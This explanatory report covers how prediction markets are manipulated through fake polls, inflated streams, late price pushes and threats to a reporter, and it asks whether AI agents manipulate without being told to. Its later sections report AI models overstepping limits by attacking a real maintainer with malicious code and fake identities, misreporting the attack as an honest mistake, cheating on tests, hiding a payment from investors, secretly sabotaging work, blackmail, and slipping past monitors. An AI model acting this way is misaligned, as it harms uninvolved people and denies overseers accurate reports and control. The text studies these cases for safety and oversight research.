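The 21-year-old man behind the polls called them a social experiment. Kalshi found no bets by him on the races, and he does not appear to have a Polymarket account, according to people quoted in Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026). A Kalshi spokesman said the small reaction showed that election markets filter out misinformation. That may be true of a mayoral race with a well-known incumbent and plenty of other news, but a fake poll could have more influence where traders have little other information.

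### Inflated public numbers

Many contracts settle based on a public count, such as how often people play a song. On 29 June 2026, "Earrings" by Malcolm Todd topped Spotify's daily US chart for the first time after its streams jumped by about 70% in a day. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 streams that it believed were artificial, and the song fell to fourth.

Before Spotify cut a hit song's inflated stream count, Kalshi had already used the figures to settle a contract on the most-streamed US song in June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity* (2026). The contract had attracted about $3 million in trading.

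Consequence's *Kalshi Trader Accuses Others of Manipulating Spotify Charts With Fake Streams* reports that the accusation came from Caleb Davies, a trader who studies Spotify data to bet on its charts. There is no public proof that anyone who bet on the chart paid for the streams, and no suggestion that Todd or his team did.

The Next Web (2026) reports Davies's estimate that the jump in streams had a one in 77 octillion chance of happening randomly. That figure assumes daily changes in streams follow a normal distribution, under which huge jumps almost never occur. Real songs sometimes go viral, so the true odds must be far less extreme. Spotify's finding that bots were involved is much stronger evidence of tampering.

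InGame published another trader's account of a similar pattern. Of about 200 songs that appeared on Spotify's chart on both a Saturday and a Sunday, 195 lost streams on the Sunday. Only four gained streams, including two that the trader already suspected someone of inflating. The trader stood to lose money if the figures held, and so had reason both to look closely and to complain.

Correcting an inflated count after a contract expires may not help the losing bettors. Kalshi's published terms for a related contract, on Spotify's most-streamed artist of the year, exclude any revision made after expiration. Under such terms, someone who inflates the count needs to avoid detection only until the contract expires.

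Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* points out that other contracts depend on viewing hours on the video site Twitch and on rankings of AI models. It adds that contracts could also depend on GitHub stars, Reddit votes and public polls.

### Pushing a price just before settlement

A settlement source can also be a market price. The best-measured case of tampering with such a source involves the five-minute bitcoin contracts described earlier, although the traders manipulated a price rather than a human decision. Dai and colleagues, at Stanford and Singapore Management University, combined records of more than 60 million Polymarket trades in these contracts with records of bitcoin trading on Binance.

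A small push to bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window could reverse the result of a Polymarket bet, because the price typically moved by less than 0.07% over the window. This was true even though the bitcoin market was much larger than the betting market. In a typical window, people traded $3.15 million of bitcoin on Binance and only about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket. When the odds were nearly even and a burst of trading went against the favoured side, the other side won 65% of the time, compared with 41% in normal windows.

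Dai and colleagues considered the innocent explanation that a firm selling these contracts might trade bitcoin to protect itself against losses. But the firm would probably do so gradually during the window, and would have little reason to once the result was almost certain. Many of the bursts came in the last ten seconds of windows that traders considered nearly decided. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the windows with unusual bursts.

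The researchers propose longer contracts, as well as the average settlement price that Polymarket has since adopted. Polymarket's 15-minute bitcoin contract settled by the same rule as its five-minute contract, but trading on Binance rose by only about 7% in its last ten seconds, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract. The price also did not reverse after the 15-minute contract settled.

Their model explains why the extra time helps. Bitcoin traders arrive one at a time before the final push. Each trader has probability *π* of knowing which way the price should move and trading in that direction, and otherwise buys or sells at random. The push can change the result only if the earlier purchases and sales nearly balance.

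After one earlier trade, the chance of this is 50%. After two, it is (1 − *π*²)/2, or 45.5% if *π* is 30%. After 20, it is about 7%.

### Threats to a reporter

A trader can try to change the news reports that settle a contract. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh. Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles did not count. People who had bet on No wanted Fabian to write that only fragments had landed.

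*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes how strangers politely asked Fabian for a correction. A faked screenshot then circulated in which he seemed to agree to one. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian. Someone calling himself Haim wrote that if Fabian made them lose $900,000, "we will invest no less than that to finish you". Haim also described Fabian's family and offered him money.

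Fabian refused and went to the police. Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities.

He considered giving in because the detail hardly mattered to anyone else. *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes him as thinking that bettors would only come back with more demands. A reporter who gave in might only need to change a few words until the bets settled, without changing what happened or even what most readers believed.

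### Token holders as deciders

About $200,000 was at stake on the missile contract at the end of 10 March, according to the Post's analysis. Traders bet another $7 million while people argued over the result. By then, they were largely betting on how the token holders who settled Polymarket's disputes would vote.

The token holders had become deciders, so a trader could try to pay, persuade or mislead them, as with a council. The faked screenshot could have misled voters looking for evidence that no missile had landed. Token holders can also bet on the contract themselves, which puts them in the same position as Alice and Bob in Chakraborty and Das's model.

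A plainly wrong ruling might make the token less valuable, but each holder would bear only part of that loss. Suppose all the tokens are worth $100 million and a bad ruling would reduce their price by 1%. Someone with 5% of the tokens would lose $50,000. Two traders in the missile market each stood to win about $400,000 if the contract settled as No, enough to cover that loss about eight times.

### What generative AI makes cheaper

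None of these schemes required generative AI. Median Strategies fooled a mayor's campaign with a website just over a week old, and Santos needed only his phone. Fabricating a number or a screenshot was already easy, so AI can save little effort on that step.

An AI agent could also reduce the work of answering questions about a fake poll. The polling database FiftyPlusOne left out the Median polls because the firm did not reply to its queries. Mary Radcliffe, the database's head of research, told Peoples and colleagues that the firm might have come up with plausible answers if it had replied. Language models can invent such answers without help, as GPT-4 did in the TaskRabbit test.

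AI also makes it easier to keep up a long correspondence. Fabian's bettors spent days writing to him by email, WhatsApp, X and Discord. In the contest with elite debaters, the AI wrote far faster than its human opponents. At that speed, an agent could write under different names to many reporters or token holders.

No published study seems to have measured how much generative AI reduces the cost of deceiving a prediction market. Generative AI would not make every part of the deception easier. A trader still needs capital to push the price of bitcoin, and someone trusted still has to repeat a fake poll.

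The profit from each lie may also be small. If each fake poll earned $20, like the hypothetical trade on Bass, 100 of them would earn an agent only $2,000. Tampering with a settlement source can be much more profitable, because a contract bought for a few cents then pays the full dollar.

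## Moving the market price to sway a decision

If council members follow the odds, a trader can mislead them without forging a report. Buying enough approval contracts would push their price from 30 cents to 50, and a local newspaper might then report that the stadium has an even chance of approval. A member who doesn't want to be on the losing side may decide to vote for it.

Several things have to go right for the trader:

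- The trader has enough money to move the price.
- The price stays wrong until the deciders, or people they listen to, have seen it.
- Those people take it for a forecast and not for one trader's bet.
- They respond in the way the trader wants. Better odds may attract donors and undecided voters, but they can also make supporters complacent and alarm opponents.
- The response is worth more to the trader than the money lost on the trades.

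### What a false price costs

With Hanson's automated market maker and *b* = $10,000 as before, a trader must buy about 8,470 contracts for $3,365, or 39.7 cents each, to move the price from 30 cents to 50. If the real chance of approval stays at 30%, the trader loses $823 on average. The trader breaks even only if the 20-point rise in price raises the real chance by nearly 10 points, to 39.7%.

Someone with more at stake outside the market can break even when the false price has a much smaller effect on the decision. For a contractor who would earn $100,000 from building the stadium, raising the chance of approval by less than one percentage point is enough.

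Other traders can profit by correcting the price. Anyone who knows that the real chance is 30% can sell contracts until the price is back at 30 cents, and on average will gain the $823 that the manipulator loses. Researchers disagree about how quickly and fully traders correct the price.

### Evidence that prices recover

Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea built a model in which a manipulator makes the market more accurate. Rhode and Strumpf explain in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (2006) that the manipulator's losses cover other traders' costs of gathering information. The argument holds only if there are traders who can find out the truth and have enough money to bet on it.

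Hanson, Oprea and David Porter also tested manipulation in a laboratory market. They gave some participants a reason to distort the price, but the others allowed for this when deciding which offers to accept, and prices were no less accurate.

In 2000, one of the researchers Rhode and Strumpf tried to move prices with real money on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa. The researcher made 11 planned investments in contracts on that year's presidential election, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to back, so the trades carried no information. The investments totaled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in those markets. On average, prices rose by about 4% in the first half hour after an investment. Other traders reversed half of that rise within two hours and all of it within twelve.

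The exchange had two linked markets, one for predicting which candidate would win the most votes and one for predicting each party's share of the vote. When the researcher traded in only one, the price in the other barely moved, so other traders apparently didn't think there was any news. When the researcher traded in both, as someone with inside information might, the effect lasted about a day.

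Rhode and Strumpf also studied election betting in New York between 1880 and 1944, when party operatives bet openly. In 1916 Democrats claimed that money was going to Wall Street to worsen Woodrow Wilson's odds and so influence farmers upstate. The researchers found 19 newspaper charges of outright manipulation, though nobody can now tell which were true. After the alleged manipulation, the odds in presidential races returned close to their earlier level within days, but the effects seemed to last longer in state and city races.

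A manipulator can achieve their aim even if the price soon recovers. On 15 October 2004, one trader's sales on the TradeSports exchange helped cut the price of George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in three minutes. The price was back to normal within the hour. The trader had put in about $20,000, and Rhode and Strumpf estimate that buying back at once would have lost a little over a tenth of it. The episode got wide press coverage for far less than the $200,000 that a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal would have cost. However, the exchange announced that a single investor had caused the fall, and the Journal and Time publicised this, so the coverage may not have made Bush look any weaker.

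### Evidence that prices stay wrong

A much larger experiment reached a different result. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, placed random bets on Manifold, a site where users create their own markets. In each of 817 markets they bet Yes until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bet No until it fell by 5, or did nothing. They then compared average prices in the Yes and No groups:

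| Time after the bets | Gap between the groups, in percentage points | Share of the original gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 | None |
| 1 week | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

One explanation, from their model, is that traders learn from the price. Someone who knows little about a question and sees a price of 55% may assume that others have good reasons for it, and so won't bet against it.

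The pushes faded faster when traders could check the same question on Metaculus. Traders closed 47% of the gap within a week in those markets, compared with 23% in the others. They closed 33% in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in the rest. Both differences were only weakly significant. Markets with more trading also recovered further, though the difference was statistically clear only for trading in the previous 24 hours.

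The markets used play money, which users could turn into charity donations at 100 units to the dollar. No bet cost more than the equivalent of $2. Traders might work harder to correct a price if they could keep the profit, so Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. They moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap narrowed, perhaps faster than before, but over about a week, prices in the Yes group were still higher on every day the researchers recorded.

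The two field experiments studied different kinds of markets, which helps explain their different results. The Iowa markets had about a thousand active investors and covered a presidential race with plenty of polls. The Manifold markets in the main experiment averaged 27 traders when the researchers bet, and many covered questions that nobody was polling. Rhode and Strumpf also made only 11 investments, too few to detect a small effect that lasted for weeks.

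Laboratory results are mixed too. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2013), Deck, Lin and Porter found that well-funded manipulators with a single aim could destroy the information in prices and mislead people who relied on them.

### How much money a manipulator needs

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated an election market with 100 well-informed traders and one "whale", a rich trader who always overvalued one side. The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to distort the price meaningfully. The price error followed a simple rule:

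price error = whale's share of the money × whale's error

In these simulations the whale overvalued its side by only 10 points, so with 40% of the money it moved the price by about 4 points. Under the same rule, a manipulator who bid much more aggressively, trading as if a 30% chance were 90%, could move the price by 4 points with about 7% of the money.

The simulated traders also received a fairly accurate signal of the state of the race at every step, which real traders in a small market may not receive. When Smart and colleagues made the simulated traders copy the market price heavily, the distortion lasted longer and the price swung back and forth. Milder copying made little difference.

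A large one-sided bet may also reflect the trader's real opinion. Before the 2024 US presidential election, observers suspected a French trader of buying Trump contracts on Polymarket to make Trump look stronger. According to The Block's *Polymarket claims no evidence of market manipulation in US election bets*, the exchange investigated and concluded that the trader was acting on personal views of the election. Fortune (2024) reported that the trader later made about $40 million.

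In the same campaign, some traders may have tried to push Trump's price below Kamala Harris's for a few hours because a second contract depended on whose price was higher. Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?* describes large trades on the day the second contract closed. Trump stayed ahead in the election market, which was one of the largest in the world at the time, so if this was an attempt at manipulation, it failed.

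### A front-runner for a few hundred dollars

The Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026) reports, as its main case, that after Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, entered the race for governor of California, one Polymarket user spent more than $44,000 on contracts that would pay out if he won. The price reached 96%, while polls gave Mahan about 4% of the vote. Other traders then bet against him and the price fell, but the New York Post and the California Post had already reported a surge of support. Reports circulating in August 2026, including the bangkokbiznews headline, claimed that a few hundred dollars could make a candidate look like the favourite, but this user spent far more.

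A CNN presenter cited Kalshi's odds on the next Speaker of the House from a market with only $16,000 in total trading. Orders waiting in markets of similar size suggested that a bet of a few hundred dollars could move the odds by as much as 10 percentage points. This is an estimate, and nobody has shown that anyone moved the odds this way. A 10-point move would change the favourite only in a close race, and it might not last.

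A gap between market odds and polls doesn't prove manipulation, because odds estimate a candidate's chance of winning while polls measure current support. San José Spotlight reported that Mahan had reached 13% on Kalshi while three polls put his support under 5%. A candidate with 5% support early in a crowded race could well have a 13% chance of winning.

Many markets are thin enough that a trader could move the price with little money. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) covers 7,466 markets on that year's congressional races. In 87% of them, people had bet less than $10,000 or very few traders held the contracts. On Polymarket, ten wallets accounted for 17% of the money traded on these races and had bet on 426 of the 470 seats. The group campaigns against corruption and wants people to distrust these prices, but its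 counts do not depend on that view.

According to Fortune (2026), Kalshi replies that traders who profit by backing the right outcome keep manipulation in check, and that events it prices at 60% happen nearly 60% of the time. But that record combines many markets, so it could hold even if somebody had distorted prices in a few of the smallest, especially if they pushed some prices up and others down.

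### Whether published odds change behaviour

There is good evidence that odds affect news coverage. Besides the stories about Mahan, CNN has a regular segment called "The Odds" that uses Kalshi's prices, and CNBC and Fox News cite prediction markets, as bangkokbiznews reports. Polymarket and Kalshi also pay influencers to spread their odds on social media.

Candidates use the odds as well. Eric Swalwell, another candidate for governor of California, cited his position on Kalshi when asking for support, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions*. The same article quotes Matthew Wein, a former adviser at the US Department of Homeland Security, who wrote about the danger of foreign influence for the Atlantic Council, a think tank. He argues that media coverage can make prices look like "arbiters of reality", and that thinly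 traded markets give people with money and a motive "disproportionate narrative power". A foreign government could afford the trades in most of the midterm markets, but what it would gain depends on whether voters respond.

Smart and colleagues describe the effect of prediction markets on elections as "empirically unresolved". They point to research suggesting that polls can change how people vote, partly because some voters like to back a winner, and odds might work the same way. If people do respond to odds, donors and party officials may matter more than voters, since they have to choose early which candidates to support. In a primary with ten candidates, someone who falsely appears to be the favourite could attract enough money to become the favourite.

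Odds can also affect whether people accept a result. Spencer Pratt, a reality television star, had high odds before the first round of the Los Angeles mayoral election in June 2026 but finished third. Some of his supporters then cited the prediction markets as evidence of fraud. The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026) quoted experts before the midterms who feared more such claims. A trader who pushed up a losing candidate's price might therefore make people less willing to accept the result, even if the trade changed no votes.

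### Markets that guide decisions

A market price affects behaviour most when the decision-maker has agreed to follow it. Some companies run internal markets to help choose between projects, and economists have proposed doing the same for public policy. In a decision market, traders typically bet on what will happen under each option.

Suppose the council opens two markets on whether the city will have a budget surplus in 2030. One counts only if the council approves the stadium, and the other only if the council rejects it. The council will choose the option whose market has the higher price and refund all trades in the other market. Traders put the chance of a surplus at 50% with the stadium and 60% without it.

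A contractor who wants the job can sell contracts in the "rejected" market until the price falls to 45 cents. The council then approves the stadium and the contractor's trades are refunded, so the manipulation costs nothing. The contractor risks a loss only if other traders push the price back up and the council rejects the stadium. In an ordinary market, the contractor would expect to lose money by distorting the price unless doing so changed the outcome.

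The council could make manipulation costly by sometimes choosing at random, so that bets in either market might stand, but few voters would accept a random decision about a stadium. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) reports online experiments with such markets, in which the amount of manipulation depended on how simple the market was.

How informative the price is also depends on whether other traders know who has an outside interest. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (2011), Yiling Chen and colleagues model a trader who benefits from a high price and a second trader who trades afterward. If the second trader knows about the first's interest, the market can often still reveal everything both of them know. The second can believe the first's trade because it is too expensive to be worth making without real information. If the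 second trader is unsure whether the first has such an interest, and the interest could be large, the second can no longer rely on the first's trade in this way, and the price loses information.

Other traders would be in this position if an AI agent traded for a contractor through an anonymous wallet. They could see the agent's trades but not what the contractor stood to gain from the council's decision.

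*Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which managers could use market prices to choose a policy. Managers made too little use of the prices when manipulators were in the market. They also chose worse policies when they suspected manipulation but there was none. Someone who dislikes what a market predicts could exploit this distrust by making a few clumsy trades that everyone notices, or just by starting a rumour of manipulation.

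### Which markets are easiest to distort

The argument that markets correct manipulated prices is strongest for national elections. Those markets have thousands of traders, frequent polls and enough money at stake to reward anyone who spots a false price. A manipulator could move the price for an hour, but keeping it wrong for a week would probably mean losing money to many other traders.

Markets on local races, early primaries and committee votes, along with companies' internal markets, look more like the ones on Manifold. Few people trade in them, and often no outside forecast exists. A price pushed 5 or 10 points can look plausible and may stay there until the decision.

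The time when people check the price can matter as much as the size of the market. A distorted price could mislead a council that checks the odds at nine on the morning of its vote, even if the price recovers by noon. An average over several weeks would be harder to distort, for the same reason that a 60-second average protected Polymarket's bitcoin contracts.

AI agents could make thin markets either more reliable or less reliable. An operator could have an agent watch thousands of small contracts and bet against any price that moved without news, work that would be too dull and poorly paid for most people. But bots that look for mispriced contracts already did much of the trading on Manifold, and the effects of pushing prices there still lasted for weeks. Agents may also slow the correction if they treat the current price as evidence. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, when every trader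 adopted the market's estimate, the price never moved back.

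## Whether AI agents manipulate without being told to

An AI agent might try to change a decision because its operator ordered it to, or because the operator asked only for profit and the agent worked out that changing the decision pays better than predicting it. Even an agent that holds no contract could have a reason to interfere, if its operator rewards accurate forecasts and interfering would make events easier to forecast. The evidence is strongest for agents that follow orders and weakest for agents rewarded for accuracy.

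### When the operator orders it

Language models often help with deception when someone asks. In the quiz experiment described earlier, Claude argued for wrong answers because the researchers told it to, and the shopping assistant hid its intent when it promoted sponsored books. Neither task was a crime, and a model might refuse to help with a crime.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a startup founder who was closing his company. At his request, the model told 11 investors how much money was left to share out. It then read files showing a $35,000 payment to the founder and a lawyer's instruction not to send the figure without approval. When an investor questioned the amount, GPT-5.5 drafted a reply that left out the payment, and it later removed the payment from the company's records.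 It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite board minutes to suggest that the directors had approved the payment.

In one other run of this scenario, the same model refused to send the notice, and in another it warned the lawyer and the investors. An operator who orders manipulation therefore risks being exposed by the agent. But the founder got most of what he wanted by asking for one ordinary-looking task at a time, and an operator could split a plan to influence a vote into similar tasks.

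### Trading programs that learned to manipulate

Simpler programs have learned to manipulate simulated markets without being told to. Reinforcement learning trains a program, by trial and error, to repeat actions that earn a reward. If the reward is profit and manipulation is profitable, the program can learn to manipulate even though nobody described manipulation to it.

*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) tested whether AI agents manipulate without being told to, using a simulated market. A financial benchmark is a published figure, often calculated from recent trades, that determines what other contracts pay. One simulated trader had holdings outside the market whose value depended on the benchmark. In some versions it followed simple rules for manipulating the benchmark, and in others it learned a strategy through reinforcement learning. The manipulator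 earned less from its trades but gained significantly more on its outside holdings. Manipulation also reduced the combined gains from trading in the market, and anyone with the opposite stake in the benchmark would probably lose money.

The Polymarket bitcoin traders had the same incentive, since they could accept a loss on bitcoin to win a bet on its price. But Shearer and Rauterberg gave their manipulator a stake in the benchmark from the start, and the other traders followed simple, fixed rules. Real traders might have noticed the manipulation and made it more expensive. The manipulating program could only trade, so it had no way to influence a person.

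Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a trading program a way to influence others through social media posts. About every 30 seconds, the program chose one number that set how many shares to buy or sell and another that set the tone of a post about the stock, which a language model then wrote. A second simulated trader read a sample of posts and traded on their general mood. The program's only goal was to maximise a reward that depended on its portfolio's value, and it had no information about what either number meant.

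With posting switched on, the program's average daily profit rose from about $533 to $803, or 50%. This figure is rough because Byrd measured it on the same trading data that the program had trained on, profits often varied by more than $1,000 between runs, and they rose for only seven of the nine securities. The trader that read the posts lost an average of only $2.45 more a day, so most of the extra profit must have come from elsewhere, probably from the historical orders that the simulation replayed, which could not react to the program's trades.

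Byrd also recounts a 2022 experiment in which a trading program discovered spoofing, which means creating a false impression of demand by placing orders and later cancelling them. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) show that price manipulation is possible in their model market. They then compare how efficiently two programs find it, one that learns by trial and error and one that starts with a correct description of the market but only rough estimates of its parameters.

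### The attack on a software maintainer

Unlike Byrd's program, a language model can process an instruction not to lie, and developers usually train it to behave honestly, but that training doesn't always work. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that all five leading models it checked had cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most did not disclose this when asked.

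AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a later, more serious case, from 25 to 28 July 2026. The institute asked agents to find protected data in a simulated computer network, and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In one run, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could not get the data by permitted means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model then concluded that the target network got software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model chose a GitHub project whose real maintainer had nothing to do with the test.

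The agent submitted a malicious change to the project and created several fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent called the problem an "honest mistake", edited its earlier activity to look harmless and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never approved the code. The agent stopped only when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

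Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. Agents in separate runs also cooperated. One posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

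AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and the test conditions made the behaviour more likely. The institute allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Faulty instructions in some runs also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. But other agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

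### Telling the model that its target was real

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were simulated characters in the test. AISI (2026) investigated the incident as a failure of alignment, meaning the model did not reliably act as intended or respect its limits. If the attack had been an honest mistake, better information should have stopped it.

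Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, restarted the run just before the agent submitted the malicious code, this time without real internet access. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the agent's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test.

Mythos 5 attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. Yet after about four edits, it usually gave the right answer when the researchers separately asked whether an attack would harm a real person and fall outside the task. Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm.

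An explicit order had more effect. When the researchers also added a section telling the agent not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%).

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They found 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, even though many human programmers also use such assistants. But the researchers caution that a model's written reasoning may not show what drives its behaviour.

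### Whether newer models behave better

The same researchers built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. They also examined each model's reasoning in runs where it did not go through with an attack.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
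| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 might have attacked if it had been easier.

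Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, while the attack rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. But in 89% of runs, Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed to the newer Claude models' better behaviour, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. The possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, and much more often in the newer Claude models' reasoning. An operator who gives one of the newer models real money can't assume that it will behave as well as it did in the simulation.

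### What carries over to a bet

Mythos 5 was trying to get a person to approve some code, and it had not bet on anything. The incident shows that an agent can invent identities and pressure a stranger over a decision, without being told to, because the decision would help it finish a task. It can also carry on after someone catches it. An agent whose task is to make money could do the same, for example to get a council to approve a stadium it has bet on.

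It is much less clear how often a trading agent would do this. In AISI's exercise, the assignment was to break into a network, whereas a trading agent's instructions would not normally involve attacking anything. A trading agent can also usually pursue its goal legitimately by making another trade. The closest equivalent to an impossible challenge might be a large losing position on the day before a vote, when no trade could recover the money but changing one person's vote could.

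Lynch and colleagues mention a case that happened outside any test. A maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent running on OpenClaw. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure him into reversing the decision. The agent had no bet on the result either, but some people use OpenClaw to bet on Polymarket.

To confirm that an AI agent, without being told to, manipulated an event it had bet on, investigators would have to show that the agent held the contract, that it influenced the event, and that its operator had not ordered the manipulation. The suspicious cases described earlier lack this evidence. There is no public proof that AI agents controlled the wallets in the bitcoin case, or that a bettor paid for the suspicious Spotify streams.

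### Refusals and staged tests

Researchers often find bad behaviour because they look for it. Lynch and colleagues adjusted their scenarios to find failures, and they warn that this may partly explain the differences between models. In one scenario, the model had objected to an experiment and had the chance to sabotage it secretly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, did so in 1 of 20. Ten other models never secretly sabotaged the experiment in a combined 200 runs, although many of them interfered openly.

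In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed cases of four leading models sabotaging safety research. Two of the models frequently refused tasks, which is inconvenient for an operator but much less dangerous than secret interference. Neither study offered the models money.

Safety training has also reduced some problems. Lynch and colleagues report that Anthropic has made substantial progress against the blackmail its models committed in earlier simulations. But Mythos 5 carried out its attacks even though it answered questions about harm correctly, and Järviniemi and colleagues think its safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

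Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides the broadest evidence on how often serious incidents happen. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training. It found four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems, and no others as serious. In all four, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but Claude had access because of a mistake.

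This suggests that such incidents are rare, but only about 2% of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to warrant a closer look. In the rest, the model probably had no outside person or system to reach. An automated search can also miss an attack if the agent's reasoning makes it look acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues write that, for this reason, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the four incidents.

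### Agents rewarded for accurate forecasts

None of these experiments rewarded accurate forecasting, so the concern about it rests on the mathematics of scoring. Suppose an operator scores an agent by its squared error. If an event has probability *p* and the agent reports it honestly, the expected error is:

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

When the stadium has a 30% chance of approval, the agent's expected error is 0.21. If the agent could lower that chance to 10%, its expected error would fall to 0.09. Raising the chance to 90% would reduce the error just as much, but would probably take more persuasion. The agent gains from greater certainty in either direction, unlike a trader holding approval contracts, who gains only if approval becomes more likely.

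The improvement of 0.12 is larger than the gap between betting markets and poll-based models in forecasts of the 2024 presidential race. Interference could therefore improve an agent's score on one question more than a much better forecasting method would. But if the operator averages the score over 1,000 questions, changing one event improves the average by only 0.00012.

An agent might not need to lie to manipulate a decision. Suppose the agent's published forecast influences council members, so that a forecast of 10% leads to a 10% chance of approval and a forecast of 50% leads to a 50% chance. Either forecast would be honest, but the expected squared error is 0.09 for the first and 0.25 for the second. An agent trained to minimise its error would learn to publish the first, which makes approval much less likely.

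An agent has this incentive only if it can affect the outcome it predicts. A model scored on its forecast of next month's council vote could improve its score by influencing the council members, if they read its forecasts or it can write to them. A model trained only on questions about past events has no way to change the outcomes.

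## Detecting traders who influence the outcome

French authorities are investigating whether someone used a hair dryer to tamper with an airport's temperature sensor and then collected on weather contracts, according to *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (2026). To prove it, they would have to show that someone heated the sensor and that this person either held the contracts or was working with someone who did.

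An investigator who suspects an AI agent of swaying the stadium vote has the same task. The evidence has to connect a position, an act of influence, and a person or firm that controlled both. Several organisations hold parts of it:

| Evidence | Who has it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Trades on Kalshi | Kalshi and the CFTC | The trader's messages and payments elsewhere |
| Trades on Polymarket's blockchain | Anyone who looks | Who owns the wallet |
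| Messages to council members | The messaging company and the recipients | Whether the sender has bet on the vote |
| Payments to council members | Banks, payment firms or a public blockchain | What the money was for |
| The agent's instructions and actions | The operator, and sometimes the company that runs the model | Accounts that the operator uses separately |

No single body sees the whole scheme. An investigator with legal powers can ask each company for its records, but first needs a reason to suspect a particular account, and a foreign company may refuse. Even complete records may not show that a message changed a vote, because the council member might have voted the same way without it.

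### Suspicious trades

Investigators often start with trading data because it is the easiest part to search. Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, screened all Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026 for trades that might rely on inside information. They scored each pairing of a wallet with a market on five signals:

- the size of the bet compared with other traders' bets
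- its size compared with the same trader's usual bets
- its profit
- how soon before the event the trader placed it
- how far the trader's bets all went in one direction

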